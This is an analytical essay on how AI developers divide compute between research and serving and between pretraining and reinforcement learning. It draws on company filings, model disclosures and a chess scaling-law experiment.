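$$\$4.5\text{ billion} \times (1 - 0.40) = \$2.7\text{ billion}$$

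Epoch AI treated this as the cost of inference and the $4.1 billion as research compute. On that reading, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute, 60% of it on research and 40% on serving. The serving figure may be somewhat too high, because the cost of delivering software usually also includes items such as customer support and payment fees.

Epoch AI's total can be checked against Anthropic's later accounts. The company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $4.38 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. It therefore spent about $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's total leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is between that figure and the roughly $3.4 billion Anthropic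 spent in the first quarter of 2026. So the total was about right, or slightly low. The 60–40 division cannot be checked in the same way, because it depends on the reported margin.

### Anthropic's stock-market filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company has to publish before it can sell shares on a US exchange. The company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, on revenue of $16.286 billion.

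Accountants record the compute used to serve paying customers as a cost of revenue, and the compute used to develop new models as research and development. The "compute and infrastructure" expense includes both, so Sacra cautions against treating the ratio of revenue to this expense as a gross margin.

Downing estimates that less than a third of the $8.945 billion was for serving. That would put serving at no more than $3.0 billion and leave about $6 billion or more for research and any other internal use.

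Using a 40% gross margin to estimate serving compute worked for 2025, but not for the first half of 2026. It would mean that Anthropic spent $9.8 billion on delivering its products in those six months, more than its entire compute bill. On Downing's estimate, each dollar of revenue required at most about 18 cents of serving compute, compared with 60 cents in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Serving share | Final runs as share of research |
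|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | about $6 billion or more | $3 billion or less | under a third | no estimate |

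The last column covers slightly different periods for MiniMax and Z.ai, as described above. Z.ai's serving share is tiny mostly because the company had only $27 million in sales in six months.

Anthropic amended its filing on November 2 to add the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, to $17.0 billion, while compute and infrastructure expense rose 77%, to $9.9 billion. If serving still cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue, it accounted for only about $1 billion of the $4.3 billion increase in that expense. The rest would have gone to research or to higher prices, and the amended accounts suggest that higher prices could explain much of it.

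### What a dollar of compute bought

About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute that Anthropic bought under short-term commitments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company told investors this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50% and Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, the amount of compute it used would have risen by about 47%, compared with a 77% rise in spending.

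A discount also lowered Anthropic's costs in the second quarter. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs an AI business, for $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed these figures to Techopedia. According to Analytics Drift, Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June 2026 while it moved onto the new chips. At the full rate, the contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter, so part of the third-quarter increase may come from the end of the discount.

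Prices like these can distort the split between research and serving as well as the total. A company that assigns the chips it rents on expensive short-term contracts to customers will report spending a larger share on serving than one that assigns them to research, even if both use the same number of chips for each purpose.

Anthropic is also changing how it pays for its chips. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that until recently the company mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip designer Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like investments and spread their cost over time, and some of that cost can appear as interest instead of operating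 expenses. A forecaster comparing 2026 with 2028 may therefore find a change in reported compute expenses that comes only from the switch to leasing.

Strauss and O'Reilly's main complaint is that Anthropic did not report how many tokens its models processed for customers, or how much of its contracted capacity is already in use. They compare this with oil and gas, where US producers have to report their output, average sale price and average production cost. With the equivalent figures for tokens, outsiders could calculate the quantity of serving instead of inferring it from a margin. Anthropic also makes more than 40% of its revenue through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has not disclosed how much it pays each of them. The same three companies supply much of its compute, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which payments are for chips and which are for sales.

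### What one Claude model costs to train

The accounts do not show how much Anthropic spends on final training runs, but a technical disclosure in December 2026 gives a rough idea. Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes RL and other post-training, so it can be taken to cover all of a model's final training.

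Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A model at the limit of 10^26 FLOP would then cost:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \times \$2 \approx \$140\text{ million}$$

The run would need about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. It would cost 1.6% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026.

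The assumption about speed suits pretraining better than RL. If half of the FLOP went to RL at 10% utilisation, the same model would cost about $350 million, or 4% of the bill. Lower numerical precision would reduce the cost, because chips can do arithmetic with 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers, and on some newer chips the difference is larger. McCandlish's figure does not specify the precision, so the true cost could be half as much.

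The word "most" in McCandlish's statement leaves room for much larger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum, argues that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which would cost about $420 million at the same rates. The statement would also hold for several small models and one very large one, even if the large one took most of the compute.

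Even so, final training runs appear to be a small part of Anthropic's compute, as they were of OpenAI's in 2024. Ten models at the full 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, or 7% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Two more at 3 × 10^26 would bring that to 12%. The figure would be lower given that most of the models took less than the limit and successive versions often share a pretrained base.

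A single model could change that. Nesov guesses that the next large one, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the same rates it would cost $2.1 billion, or about a fifth of the bill for the third quarter of 2026, though newer chips would reduce the cost. A forecaster who saw the share of final runs jump in 2027 might conclude that Anthropic had changed its mind about scale, when the jump was due only to the timing of a large model.

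### Newer figures for OpenAI and SpaceX

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs, perhaps $16 billion, went to Microsoft. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total compute spending for 2024, which fits reasonably well with You's finding that the company's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year.

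The payments to Microsoft show much less about the split. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is its largest supplier of compute but also receives a share of its revenue. Counting all of this as serving compute would therefore overestimate serving. Microsoft also provides chips for research, and OpenAI has to decide how to divide each bill among its accounting categories.

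SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also rents chips to it. It reported its first profit as a public company in October 2026, thanks to its AI business, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's contract alone brings in $15 billion a year at the full rate.

SpaceX could have kept those chips, so one might infer that its managers expected less than $1.25 billion a month of benefit from training their own models on them. This revealed preference is fairly good evidence about the last batch of chips but weaker evidence about the returns to training in general, because SpaceX may have had more chips than its researchers could use well, or may have wanted steady income. Anthropic was willing to pay $1.25 billion a month for the same capacity.

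Renting also makes it harder to add up the industry's compute from company accounts. These chips earn SpaceX money from a customer, so they look like commercial use in its accounts, even though Anthropic may be running experiments on them. An analyst who counts the chips once for each company would overstate both how much compute the industry has and how much it uses commercially.

### Why final runs are such a small part of research

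This may mean the labs believe that better algorithms, which come out of experiments, matter more than larger training runs. Anthropic's plans offer some support for that interpretation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to speed up AI development, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan would probably put a lot of compute into research.

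Anthropic could also have afforded much larger final runs. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the limit McCandlish gave, would cost about $1.4 billion at the rates used above, or 16% of the compute bill for one half-year. A lack of money therefore probably didn't keep most Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. But there are reasons to train smaller models besides a preference for algorithms. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months. If the extra compute went into a larger model, each answer would also cost more to serve.

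Exploration may require a lot of compute, whatever the labs believe. Researchers at the frontier do not know in advance which ideas will work at scale, so they spend compute on many attempts, most of which fail. Denain and Wu suggest testing this explanation on companies behind the frontier, which can read published papers, imitate successful products or train on the output of stronger models. These companies should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their research compute.

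MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would have given it a good source to learn from. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share was only 12.3%, and MiniMax's would be about the same without the Hailuo models. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter, and the influence of GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's figure further weakens the comparison. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a few weeks later, the figures for both Chinese companies would have appeared to support the theory strongly.

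The breadth of the category probably also explains part of the result. Research compute, as Denain and Wu use the term, covers everything a lab does apart from serving customers. That includes final training runs, failed experiments, and large models that the lab never releases but uses to write training data for smaller ones. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on such a model in 2024, reclassifying that spending as part of the released model's training would have doubled the share of final runs to about 20%.

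The category also includes employees' use of AI, which is growing. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in an interview that the company could earn billions of dollars more by selling the compute its employees use to run Claude, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Engineers use much of this compute to have Claude write code. This is inference, and it may help the company make progress, but it is neither an experiment nor a training run. It is unclear how much of the $6 billion or more in the table is for such work.

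The competitive pressure that Amodei describes probably keeps research budgets high as well. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*).

The accounts are therefore good evidence that final training runs are a small part of labs' compute spending, but they give little evidence of why. They also don't separate pretraining experiments from RL experiments, so they don't show which kind of training researchers were trying to improve.

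### Why the serving share changes

The serving share of a company's compute is the product of two business figures divided by the total bill:

$$\text{serving share} = \frac{\text{revenue} \times \text{serving compute per dollar of revenue}}{\text{total compute}}$$

Serving took 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 ($4.5 billion of revenue times 0.60, divided by $6.8 billion of total compute) and at most a third in the first half of 2026 ($16.3 billion times at most 0.18, divided by $8.9 billion). Half-yearly revenue had risen about sevenfold from the 2025 average, while total compute had risen 2.6 times. If serving compute per dollar of revenue had stayed the same, serving would have needed more compute than Anthropic had. Serving's share fell because that ratio dropped by more than two-thirds.

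Anthropic may have learned to produce tokens more cheaply, or customers may have moved to more expensive products. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without token volumes. Either could explain the fall from 40% to under a third, even if Anthropic's researchers did not become more confident in research.

Amodei explained that demand can also raise the serving share without any change in a lab's plans. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, so the chips it had in mid-2026 largely reflected what its managers expected in early 2025. Buying too little means turning customers away, but Rao said in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business."

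Research can fall as a share of a lab's compute spending even when the research programme hasn't changed. For example, a lab might contract for $10 billion of compute, planning to use $7 billion for research and $3 billion for serving. If demand is 50% higher than expected, serving needs $4.5 billion of compute at the contract price. Taking the extra capacity from research would cut the research share from 70% to 55%. The lab could instead rent more chips at short notice. If these cost 50% more than the contract price, it would pay $2.25 billion for them, bringing its total bill to $12.25 billion. Research would keep all its chips, but its share of the bill would fall to 57%. An outsider who saw only the shares could hardly tell these two cases apart.

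Pricing decisions have a similar effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 through lower prices on new models and contractual discounts. After an earlier price cut, customers' use grew by far more than the size of the cut would have suggested, according to the digest of Rao's interview. More use requires more chips for serving, so a company can raise its serving share by trying to win customers from a competitor, even if its view of research hasn't changed.

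The shares are more informative when a lab is short of chips, because it then gives up revenue for every chip it keeps for research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. Anthropic still spent at least two-thirds of its compute bill for that half-year on uses other than serving customers. Its managers must have thought that the last chips they kept back were worth at least as much as the revenue those chips could have earned. They may also have had practical reasons for not moving more chips to serving, since moving a large training job takes time and a shortage may not last. But Rao's remark about internal use suggests that the company knew roughly what it was giving up. The choice is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic valued research and internal use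 highly in early 2026, but it doesn't show whether the chips were running pretraining experiments, RL experiments or copies of Claude writing code for Anthropic's engineers.

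## Developers' disclosures of how much training is reinforcement learning

Outsiders depend on what developers publish about individual models to separate RL from pretraining. Companies that keep their models' parameters private usually announce a multiple, such as ten times as much RL as in the previous model. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish chip-hours, costs or token counts, which outsiders can use to calculate RL's share of training.

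### Grok 4

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025. In *Grok 4* (2025), the company described using Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". A slide in the launch presentation appeared to show that Grok 4 used equal amounts of compute for RL and pretraining, and about as much pretraining compute as its predecessor, Grok 3.

Accounts also differ on what the presentation's figure of "ten times" referred to. The Information reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World reported that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba was comparing Grok 4's RL with that of rival companies' models. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applies the tenfold increase to all of Grok 4's training. Musk spoke of "100 times more training than Grok 2", made up of a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another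 from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

The slide makes The Information's version the most plausible. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 each received 100 units of pretraining, and RL rose from 10 units to 100, then total training rose from 110 units to 200, less than double. Musk's factor of 100 would then come from multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL. If Grok 2 received 10 units of pretraining and very little RL, Grok 4's total was only about 20 times Grok 2's.

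xAI's announcement did not give a unit. A claim of equality most likely refers to GPU-time, which is what a company allots when it assigns a cluster to a job. The FLOP could still be far from equal, because chips reach a much lower utilisation when they generate rollouts.

Outside estimates put Grok 3's pretraining at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the limit that McCandlish gave for most of the Claude models of 2026. It is roughly what 100,000 H100s perform in three months at 40% utilisation. To guess the utilisation of RL, outsiders looked at xAI's prices. The company charged customers $3 for a million tokens of input to Grok 4 and $15 for a million tokens of output. Processing input resembles pretraining, and writing output resembles generating a rollout. If both prices are proportional to chip time, chips do only a fifth as much arithmetic per hour when they generate text. Equal GPU-time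 would then give:

$$\text{RL compute} = \frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{5} = 6 \times 10^{25}\text{ FLOP}$$

$$\text{RL share} = \frac{6 \times 10^{25}}{3 \times 10^{26} + 6 \times 10^{25}} \approx 17\%$$

This is probably too low, because RL also includes adjusting the parameters, which resembles pretraining and can reach a similar utilisation. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reports that, for its largest model, generating rollouts took 43.8% of the cost of RL, adjusting the parameters took 43.5%, and grading took 12.7%. Generation can take up much more of the time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two small models for Cantonese, it accounted for 81% and 87% of a typical training step in the main RL stage.

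The table applies both patterns to Grok 4, on the assumptions that RL and pretraining used equal GPU-time, that adjusting the parameters during RL was as efficient as pretraining, and that the rest of RL was a fifth as efficient.

| How RL used its GPU-time | RL compute (FLOP) | RL share |
|---|---|---|
| All as efficiently as pretraining | 3 × 10^26 | 50% |
| 56.5% on generation and grading, as for Xiaomi's model | 1.6 × 10^26 | 35% |
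| 85% on generation, as for the Cantonese models | 1.0 × 10^26 | 24% |
| All at a fifth of pretraining's efficiency | 6 × 10^25 | 17% |

The factor of five is a guess. Prices include profit, and many developers charge five times as much for output as for input even though their models and chips differ. Xiaomi's breakdown allows a rough check. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter (one that the model uses on that token), and a forward and backward pass together take about 6. If Xiaomi's model generated each token once and trained on it once, training took three times the FLOP of generation. The two cost the same, so generation was about a third as efficient as training. The true ratio may differ because Xiaomi discards some rollouts and some of the text in rollouts comes from tools.

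"At pretraining scale" could also mean something weaker than equal GPU-time. A job that ran on all 200,000 GPUs for nine days would have matched or exceeded pretraining in the number of chips used at once, but with only a fifth of the GPU-time. xAI also reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. If that gain came from higher utilisation, ten times as many FLOP would have required only 1.7 times as much GPU-time.

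The evidence that RL grew very quickly between Grok 3 and Grok 4 is stronger than the evidence that it reached half of training compute. Even an equal split would be weak evidence about the returns to RL, because xAI had a recent base model and about twice as many chips as it had used to pretrain that model. RL was therefore an obvious way to use the new capacity without waiting for another pretraining run.

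### OpenAI's o3

When OpenAI (2025) released o3 three months earlier, it similarly wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and reasoning at inference. The passage is about scaling RL, so "training compute" most likely means RL compute. OpenAI did not state a baseline, but the announcement mainly compares o3 with o1.

A tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 is compatible with almost any RL share. o3's RL would have used 1% as much compute as its pretraining if o1's used 0.1%, and as much as its pretraining if o1's used 10%. Epoch AI's assumption that RL used 1–30% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and its immediate successors narrows the possibilities. If both models fall within that range, o1's figure was 1–3% and o3's was 10–30%, so RL would make up 9–23% of o3's total training compute. This estimate depends on Epoch AI's assumption,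 but it fits the account in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025). Written two months after o3's release, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described the labs' spending on RL as generally small compared with their spending on pretraining.

OpenAI increased both RL and inference compute for o3, so part of the model's improvement could have come from longer reasoning. The company also reported that o3 performed better than o1 at equal cost and response time, which suggests that extra inference does not explain all of the improvement. But OpenAI also trained o3 to search the web, run programs and manipulate images, and the comparison does not separate the effect of these tools from that of more RL.

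### Models built on another developer's base

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, went further with RL than xAI or OpenAI. It built its coding model Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as its predecessor but scaled RL 20 times further, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. The consultancy Digital Applied reports that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model.

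Post-training can include work other than RL, so RL alone may have used less compute than pretraining. If RL made up nearly all of post-training, the two statements together imply that the first Composer's RL used at least 5% as much compute as its pretraining. Cursor's RL share would then have risen from about 5% to more than 50% in a single release.

Such a change might mean that RL had become far more attractive to a company that pays for both kinds of training. That inference may not hold for a company that starts from another developer's model, as Cursor did for its later models. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor states that it built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor did not choose how much pretraining Kimi K2.5 received and could not have moved any of that compute to RL.

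Suppose a company has $60 million for training and can download a base model that another developer spent $50 million to train. If the company pretrains its own model instead, it may spend the first $50 million only reproducing what it could have downloaded for free. If it takes the free model and spends the whole $60 million on RL, RL accounts for 55% of the $110 million spent on training the finished model. This could be the right choice for the company even if a lab that pays for its own pretraining should spend only a quarter of its budget on RL.

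For such a company, the real alternative is often continued pretraining, which means training the downloaded model on more text or code before starting RL. Cursor did this for Composer 2. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that lowering the model's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL. Digital Applied (2026) repeats another outlet's estimate that Cursor's own work accounted for about 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5. That figure is third-hand, and it combines continued pretraining with RL.

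Cursor's next model is better evidence of the company's view of pretraining. Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, on a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. Once Cursor had access to that many chips, it decided that RL on another developer's base model was not enough.

Figures from smaller developers show that RL's share of training compute means little when it leaves out the original pretraining. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that took about 35,000 GPU-hours for continued pretraining and preparation for it, 17,205 for supervised training with worked examples, and 763 for the RL run that produced the released model. RL's share was 1.4%. For the Cantonese models, it was 84%, with 1,697 GPU-hours for the main RL stage and 327 for the other kinds of training. Both shares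 are probably accurate, and they differ largely because the teams did different amounts of continued pretraining.

### Open-weight models with their own pretraining

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives one of the clearest accounts of a complete training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips for pretraining, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training therefore took 0.18% of the total, and RL, which was part of it, took at most that much. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run cost about $5.6 million and post-training $10,000.

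DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, when RL for reasoning had only just begun to spread. Xiaomi's figures from October 2026 show how far an open-weight developer had gone by then. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. It did not give a comparable price for pretraining, but it published each model's active parameters and the number of tokens it processed, which is enough for an estimate. The Pro model has 42 billion active parameters and processed 30 trillion tokens:

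$$6 \times (42 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24}\text{ FLOP}$$

At 25% utilisation on H800s and $2 an hour, this much pretraining would cost about $17 million, and RL would account for 13% of the combined cost. With Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price, RL's share could be from 6% to 22%. The same method gives about 8% for Flash, with a range of 4% to 15%. Between pretraining and RL, Xiaomi also put both models through mid-training on a mixture of text and agents' work. Counting mid-training would lower RL's share.

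These are shares of dollars spent. If generation and grading were a third as efficient as pretraining, RL made up about 9% of the Pro model's FLOP.

This modest share of RL produced large gains for Xiaomi's models. RL raised the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 58.4 to 72.6. It raised Flash's score from 48.7 to 65.7, well above the Pro model's score before RL. By the estimates above, Flash's pretraining and RL together cost around $11 million, compared with $17 million for the Pro model's pretraining alone. On this test, RL therefore improved scores more than the additional pretraining compute did. However, Xiaomi had trained both models on many coding tasks in RL, so RL probably helped more on this test than it would on most others.

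*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's largest model has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. That takes about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $22 million at the same assumed rates. To equal that cost, DeepSeek's RL spending would have to be more than eight times what Xiaomi spent on its Pro model.

Other published figures hardly narrow the range. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, with RL in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model can run programs, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If each sandbox held one rollout and the model trained on every rollout once, RL would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP at 10,000 tokens per rollout, or 5.5 × 10^24 at 130,000 tokens, about the average for Xiaomi's models. If K3's pretraining covered 30 trillion tokens, RL would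 account for 2% of the combined pretraining and RL compute in the first case and 23% in the second.

The table brings the cases together. "Certainty" refers to the share itself, which can be uncertain even when the developer's statement is clear.

| Model | RL share of training | Unit | Basis | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50% | GPU-time | launch slide; xAI gives only "pretraining scale" | low |
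| Grok 4 | 17–35% | FLOP | the same, with assumed utilisation | low |
| o3 | 9–23% | FLOP | tenfold increase stated by OpenAI; Epoch AI's assumed range | low |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 50% for all post-training | not given | Cursor's claim, as reported by Digital Applied | medium |
| DeepSeek-V3 | less than 0.2% | GPU-time | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | high |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 13% (6–22%) | dollars | RL cost from *MiMo-V2.6*; estimated pretraining cost | medium |
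| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 8% (4–15%) | dollars | the same | medium |
| Kimi K3 | 2–23% | FLOP | sandbox count from CodePointer; assumed rollout length and pretraining tokens | very low |
| Indian-language model | 1.4%, without original pretraining | GPU-time | *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | high |
| Cantonese models | 84%, without original pretraining | GPU-time | *CantoneseLLM v2* | high |

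Among the models whose developers did their own pretraining, the best-documented RL shares are far below half. These low shares don't make the claim for Grok 4 implausible, because xAI had many more chips than DeepSeek or Xiaomi and may have scaled RL much further. But no developer in the table has published enough to show that RL used as many FLOP as pretraining.

### What the shares leave out

Failed runs are the easiest omission to measure. The developers of the Cantonese models used another 775 GPU-hours on failed RL attempts, adding 46% to the GPU-hours of the main RL stage. If Xiaomi's failed RL runs added the same proportion and its $2.6 million excluded them, RL's share for the Pro model would be 18% instead of 13%. The developers of the Indian-language model say their GPU-hours exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Pretraining runs can fail too, so counting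 every failure would not always raise RL's share.

In distillation, one model learns from another's output, so it benefits from RL compute that is counted under the other model. During post-training, DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly from DeepSeek's R1 models, which had learned to do so through RL. V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training include none of that RL. Counting R1's training toward V3 would raise V3's RL share by about one percentage point for every 28,000 GPU-hours included.

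The specialist recipes that Lambert describes have made the problem worse. Xiaomi introduced the method with an earlier MiMo model, and Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that have since used it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining, $4 million on RL for each of five specialists, and $1 million on training the final model to imitate them. Post-training is 1% of the final model's cost if the specialists count as experiments, and 17% if they count as part of the final model.

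Labs may not count the compute used to generate synthetic data as training. Patel and AJ know of at least one lab that generates such data on serving chips when customers are not using them. A company needs enough chips for its busiest hours, so using them at other times adds little cost, and the lab may well record that cost under serving. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and an outsider who knew only the length of the RL run would not see the work of creating and checking them. GPU-hours also exclude the CPUs that run most RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks.

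Developers increasingly use one base model for several releases, which makes it unclear how much pretraining to attribute to each release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, by training its previous flagship for longer on an AI-generated dataset, then applying supervised training and RL. OpenAI's reported reuse of GPT-4o raises the same question.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on one pretraining run and makes three models from it, each with $50 million of its own RL. RL accounts for a third of the cost of training each model, but 60% of the lab's total spending on final runs ($150 million of $250 million). This may be one reason SemiAnalysis's estimate of post-training's share of all compute at OpenAI and Anthropic is much higher than the RL shares of the individual models above.

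### Why developers publish these figures

Developers decide which figures to release, and their reasons affect what outsiders learn. xAI had just doubled the size of its cluster and wanted to show that more compute produced a better model. At launch it gave viewers a number that suggested scale, but it had not published a model card (a document describing how a model works and how its developer tested it) or its training methods, so viewers lacked the details they needed to interpret the number.

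Cursor had a different reason to emphasise RL. Customers might ask why they should pay for a model built on someone else's. Cursor can answer that its own training used more compute than the base model's pretraining, whatever that implies about the returns to RL.

Some developers would rather appear to use few resources for RL. Alibaba reported using fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs in one stage of RL for its Qwen3 model. Patel and AJ note that Alibaba gave no number for the next stage, which covered more than 20 subjects, and they believe it was much larger. They add that choosing the pairs for the earlier stage took a lot of compute, because each problem had to be difficult for the model but still within its ability.

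In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) aim to persuade other institutions that they can afford their own frontier model. The team, mainly from the information company Thomson Reuters, adapted an open-weight Qwen model for legal, tax and news work. They report that the final training run cost less than $450,000, which is consistent with their hardware. The run lasted three weeks, and they had up to 368 Nvidia B200 chips, which would supply about 185,000 GPU-hours in that time. If they used all the chips, the run cost no more than about $2.40 per GPU-hour. They also report that developing the models cost around $40 million, including staff and outside experts, so the final run accounted for only about 1% of the total.

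A developer can also emphasise one stage of training while using more compute on another. Xiaomi calls RL "the central training paradigm" for improving large models, yet it probably used several times as much compute on pretraining. The statement may still honestly reflect what its researchers expect. Xiaomi used so little compute on RL that it could multiply the amount with a modest addition to the total, and its scores were still improving as it used more.

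A closed lab that has found the best split between pretraining and RL has a good reason to keep it secret, because competitors could copy it without paying for the experiments. Labs have less to lose by announcing how many times they have multiplied their RL compute, and they are more likely to do so after a large increase than after one of only 30%. Averaging the published multiples of 10 for Grok 4, 10 for o3 and 20 for Composer 1.5 would therefore probably overestimate how fast RL compute was growing at a typical lab.

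## Experiments on dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A developer that reports the share of compute it used for RL has usually trained its model with only one split, so nobody can tell how the model would have turned out with another. In a controlled experiment, researchers train similar models with many splits, so they can measure the gain from a little more compute at each stage. Outsiders who rely on company disclosures have to infer that gain by assuming that the lab divided its compute so that a little more would have helped equally at each stage. Researchers can run these experiments only on small models because larger ones are too expensive to train repeatedly.

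### Chess as a test case

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers chose chess because small models can learn the game and a program can check every move.

The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. In pretraining, they learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on worked examples. Each example listed several ways a position might continue and then gave the best one. Finally, in RL, the models attempted chess puzzles, many of which required several correct moves in a row. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise.

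To compare ways of dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), the researchers took models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters at different stages of pretraining, gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning, and ran RL on each. This produced 36 combinations. Within a fixed compute budget, a model with less pretraining had more compute left for RL.

The experiments measured compute in FLOP, counting the usual 6 FLOP per parameter for each pretraining token. Each rollout token takes about 10 FLOP per parameter because the model must generate it and train on it, and a reference copy of the model, used to limit how far the model drifts during training, must also process it.

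### The joint scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from inputs such as its size, data and compute. Shen and colleagues' law covers both stages of training:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{RL} - \log_{10} C_{ref}\right)$$

R is the proportion of puzzles that the model solves on the first attempt. L is its pretraining loss, N its number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the predicted score. The function g is the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

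The first function has the form:

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

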